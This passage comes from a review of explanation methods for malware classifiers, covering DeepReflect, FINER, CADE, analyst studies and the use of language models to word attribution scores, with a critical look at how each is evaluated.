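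When an attacker has altered a program and the classifier misses it, the closest comparison is the original version. *PhilaeX* (2022) uses attribution to identify which features were active in Android malware that attackers had changed to evade a detector. Such malware is good for testing explanations because anyone who has both versions can find out exactly what changed, but most missed malware comes without an earlier version to compare.

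### From features to functions

Analysts investigate functions rather than single bytes or opcodes, and two systems try to point them to the malicious ones. DeepReflect, which Downing, Mirsky and colleagues, in *DeepReflect*, published in 2021, does this without a malware classifier. It describes each of a program's first 20,000 basic blocks by 18 numbers, such as how many arithmetic instructions and network calls the block contains. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns to reproduce the blocks of benign programs. DeepReflect highlights any block *i* with a high reconstruction error,

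*e_i* = (1/18) Σ_*j* (*x_ij* − *x̂_ij*)²,

where *x_ij* is the block's *j*-th number and *x̂_ij* the reconstructed value. The idea is that code unlike anything in benign programs is probably malicious.

Downing and colleagues report that DeepReflect finds 80% of malicious components, compared with 43% for CAPA, a tool that uses hand-written rules. But they set DeepReflect's threshold separately for each test program so that it would find 80% of the malicious functions. The result that matters is therefore how many harmless functions it highlights at that threshold. *基于二进制重构的恶意函数异常检测方法* (田, 彭 and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor to DeepReflect, MalMiner, which also finds 80% but has a false-positive rate 15.8 percentage points lower. In that paper's test, CAPA found about 69%, so its result evidently depends heavily on the programs or the setup.

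DeepReflect also located malicious functions better than SHAP did, but this is weak evidence against SHAP. The classifier that SHAP explained had an accuracy of 83.9% and used different features from DeepReflect's. If that classifier recognised malware by something other than the malicious functions, a correct explanation would have scored badly.

DeepReflect can help an analyst see what a program does, but it can't explain why a classifier got the program wrong. Its results also depend on the benign programs in its training data. Downing and colleagues warn that if none of those programs used the network, DeepReflect would highlight all network code.

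FINER (He et al.) fine-tunes a classifier before explaining it. It first uses attribution to find the most important functions in the training files, then makes altered copies in which code from benign programs replaces some of the functions. It labels a copy of a malicious file benign if the important functions were replaced, and malicious if other functions were replaced. It also alters benign files that the classifier had wrongly flagged and labels all of those copies benign. After fine-tuning the classifier on the copies, FINER combines several attribution methods into one score per function, giving more weight to methods that do well on a deletion test for the file being explained.

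He and colleagues tested FINER on two malware detectors and a vulnerability detector. On the Windows malware detector, replacing the 25 functions that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the predicted probability of malware by 0.10 on average before fine-tuning and by 0.19 afterwards. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.4%. However, the fine-tuning trains the classifier to lower its output when the highlighted functions are replaced, which is what the deletion test measures, so the improvement doesn't show that those functions are malicious. If the attribution method overlooked the malicious code in a training file, the copy with the highlighted functions replaced still contains that code but is labelled "benign".

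The fine-tuning also means that an explanation of the new classifier may not apply to a mistake the old one made.

The method for turning feature scores into function scores also makes a large difference. For gradient-based methods, FINER adds up the absolute scores of all the features in a function. The FINER paper compared this with picking the functions that contain the most high-scoring features. On average, the two approaches had less than half of their selected functions in common, and the second did much worse on the deletion test. But adding absolute scores favours long functions and discards the sign, so a function that pushed strongly towards "benign" can rank first in the explanation of a false alarm.

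### Checking explanations against reverse engineering

Both systems were tested against malicious functions that people had identified by hand, which is rare because it takes so much work. Downing and colleagues used Rbot, Pegasus and Carbanak, three malware programs with available source code. They marked the malicious functions in the source code, then used strings and API calls to find them in the compiled programs. They couldn't find 14% to 30% of the malicious functions and left those labelled as benign.

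They also found mistakes in their labels. One function that DeepReflect seemed to have highlighted wrongly turned out to delete the history of remote-desktop connections, so they relabelled it as malicious. Correcting such errors is reasonable, but the labels are no longer fully independent of the tool if researchers look for errors mainly where its output disagrees with the labels. Having a second analyst label all functions without seeing the tool's output would avoid this problem.

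He and colleagues tested FINER on the same three programs, which span 13 files. They measured AUC, this time for ranking malicious functions above harmless ones. FINER's AUC was on average 17.8% higher than DeepReflect's and 43.8% higher than that of integrated gradients on the original classifier. This result is better evidence than the deletion test because the fine-tuning didn't use the function labels.

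The test is small, though, and five of the 13 files have only one or two malicious functions. One Carbanak file has 107 functions, of which one is malicious. According to the paper's text, FINER ranks that function 11th and DeepReflect ranks it 41st, which corresponds to AUCs of 0.906 and 0.623. The paper's table lists an AUC of 0.957 for DeepReflect on this file, so either the rank or the listed AUC must be wrong.

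Tests of this kind don't work on false alarms. A harmless installer has no malicious functions to find, so its AUC is undefined. Even for malware, reverse engineering shows what the program does, but not which parts the classifier relied on.

### Edits that keep the program working

Editing the program and classifying it again shows directly how the classifier responds. Developers are in a good position to do this with a false alarm because they have the source code. The developer of the packed installer can build four versions that all do the same thing:

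| Version | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Packed, unsigned | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Packed, signed | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Unpacked, unsigned | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Unpacked, signed | −2.3 | 0.09 |

The versions behave identically, so any difference in output must come from their form. With a neural network, the four outputs would also show whether signing affects the result differently for packed and unpacked files. Packing changes many features, and the outputs wouldn't show which of them was responsible, but a developer who only wants to remove the false alarm may not need to know.

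This is much harder with missed malware, because analysts rarely have its source code. CADE avoids the problem by changing features instead of programs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's altered file has to run and keep its malicious behaviour, whereas CADE's replaced features don't have to describe a working program. A list of 45 replaced features therefore doesn't show how to build a file that the classifier would get right.

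Downing and colleagues edited malware at the source level. They compiled Rbot with five kinds of obfuscation, such as replacing instructions with equivalent ones and adding branches the program never takes. They also inserted harmless code into 12 malicious functions from the three programs. Neither change had much effect on which functions DeepReflect highlighted. Researchers could use the same edited programs to test a classifier and its explanations together. If obfuscation changes the verdict, an accurate explanation should identify something the obfuscation altered.

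### What analysts do with explanations

Few researchers have studied whether explanations help analysts. In 2023, Mink and colleagues published interviews with 18 security practitioners in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. The participants found explanations useful for checking a model and understanding security events, but said existing methods didn't fit their next tasks. They generally wanted machine learning to work alongside hand-written rules, although they didn't always find the rules easier to interpret. Because these interviews record what practitioners think they need, they don't show whether an explanation leads them to the right conclusion.

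In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, also from 2023, Aonzo and colleagues measured decisions instead. They had 72 novices and 38 experts play a game in which they classified unknown programs from reports of what the programs did in a protected environment. Experts and novices relied on roughly the same features, but two machine-learning models that classified the same programs used the information differently from the players. An accurate explanation may therefore name features that an analyst would never consider, and it would be a mistake to reject it for that reason. The players did not receive explanations of a classifier's verdicts, so the study doesn't show how they would have used them.

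*SoK* (2022), a review of explanations in security, includes an interview with one malware expert and a comparison of methods on a PDF malware classifier. Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP gave similar feature rankings, while LIME, SHAP and a method that covers up features gave very different ones. The review notes that the rankings don't necessarily match what experts know about malicious PDF files, and it recommends giving users guidance on how to act on the rankings.

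Downing and colleagues had five analysts label functions that DeepReflect had highlighted in real malware. They report that the tool reduces the number of functions an analyst has to examine by 85% on average. The figure does not measure time saved, and an analyst who examines only the remaining 15% will miss any malicious function among the rest.

None of these studies tested whether explanations help people find the cause of a wrong verdict. To test this, researchers could give analysts misclassified programs, some with real explanations, some with random ones and some with none, and measure how often the analysts identify the cause. The random explanations would matter because a highlighted function can influence an analyst even if the highlight is meaningless.

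### Explanations written by language models

Language models could make attribution scores easier to read. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) describes a system that trains boosted decision trees on EMBER's features and uses SHAP to identify the important ones. It then fine-tunes language models to explain the reasoning behind the classifier's verdicts in plain language, which numerical feature importance doesn't do. The study compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small number of added parameters.

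Such a text can describe the file, or malware in general, instead of the classifier. Given the scores for the packed installer, a language model might write that the program hides its code and conceals its publisher, as malware often does. The classifier had an entropy value and a missing signature, both common in harmless installers, but no information about anyone's intention to hide something. The text would make the false alarm more believable and therefore harder to correct.

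A language model might also recognise the program as an ordinary installer and write that it is harmless. This would be a useful second opinion, but it wouldn't explain why the classifier got it wrong.

Researchers can test whether a language model's explanation describes the classifier by keeping the file's description the same and swapping two scores, so that the ordinary resources get +1.5 and the high-entropy section gets −0.3. The explanation should now attribute the verdict to the resources. If it still cites the entropy, the language model is relying on prior knowledge of malware. Comparing the text with human-written reference explanations wouldn't reveal this, because a fluent description of typical malware can closely resemble a good explanation.

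Even a text that passes this test can't be more accurate than the scores it is based on. It also can't include the fact that packed benign programs were rare in the training data unless somebody gives the language model that information. A more useful input would include the number of similar benign and malicious training files and the classifier's output for edited versions of the program. The developer could then check each claim in the text against a number.
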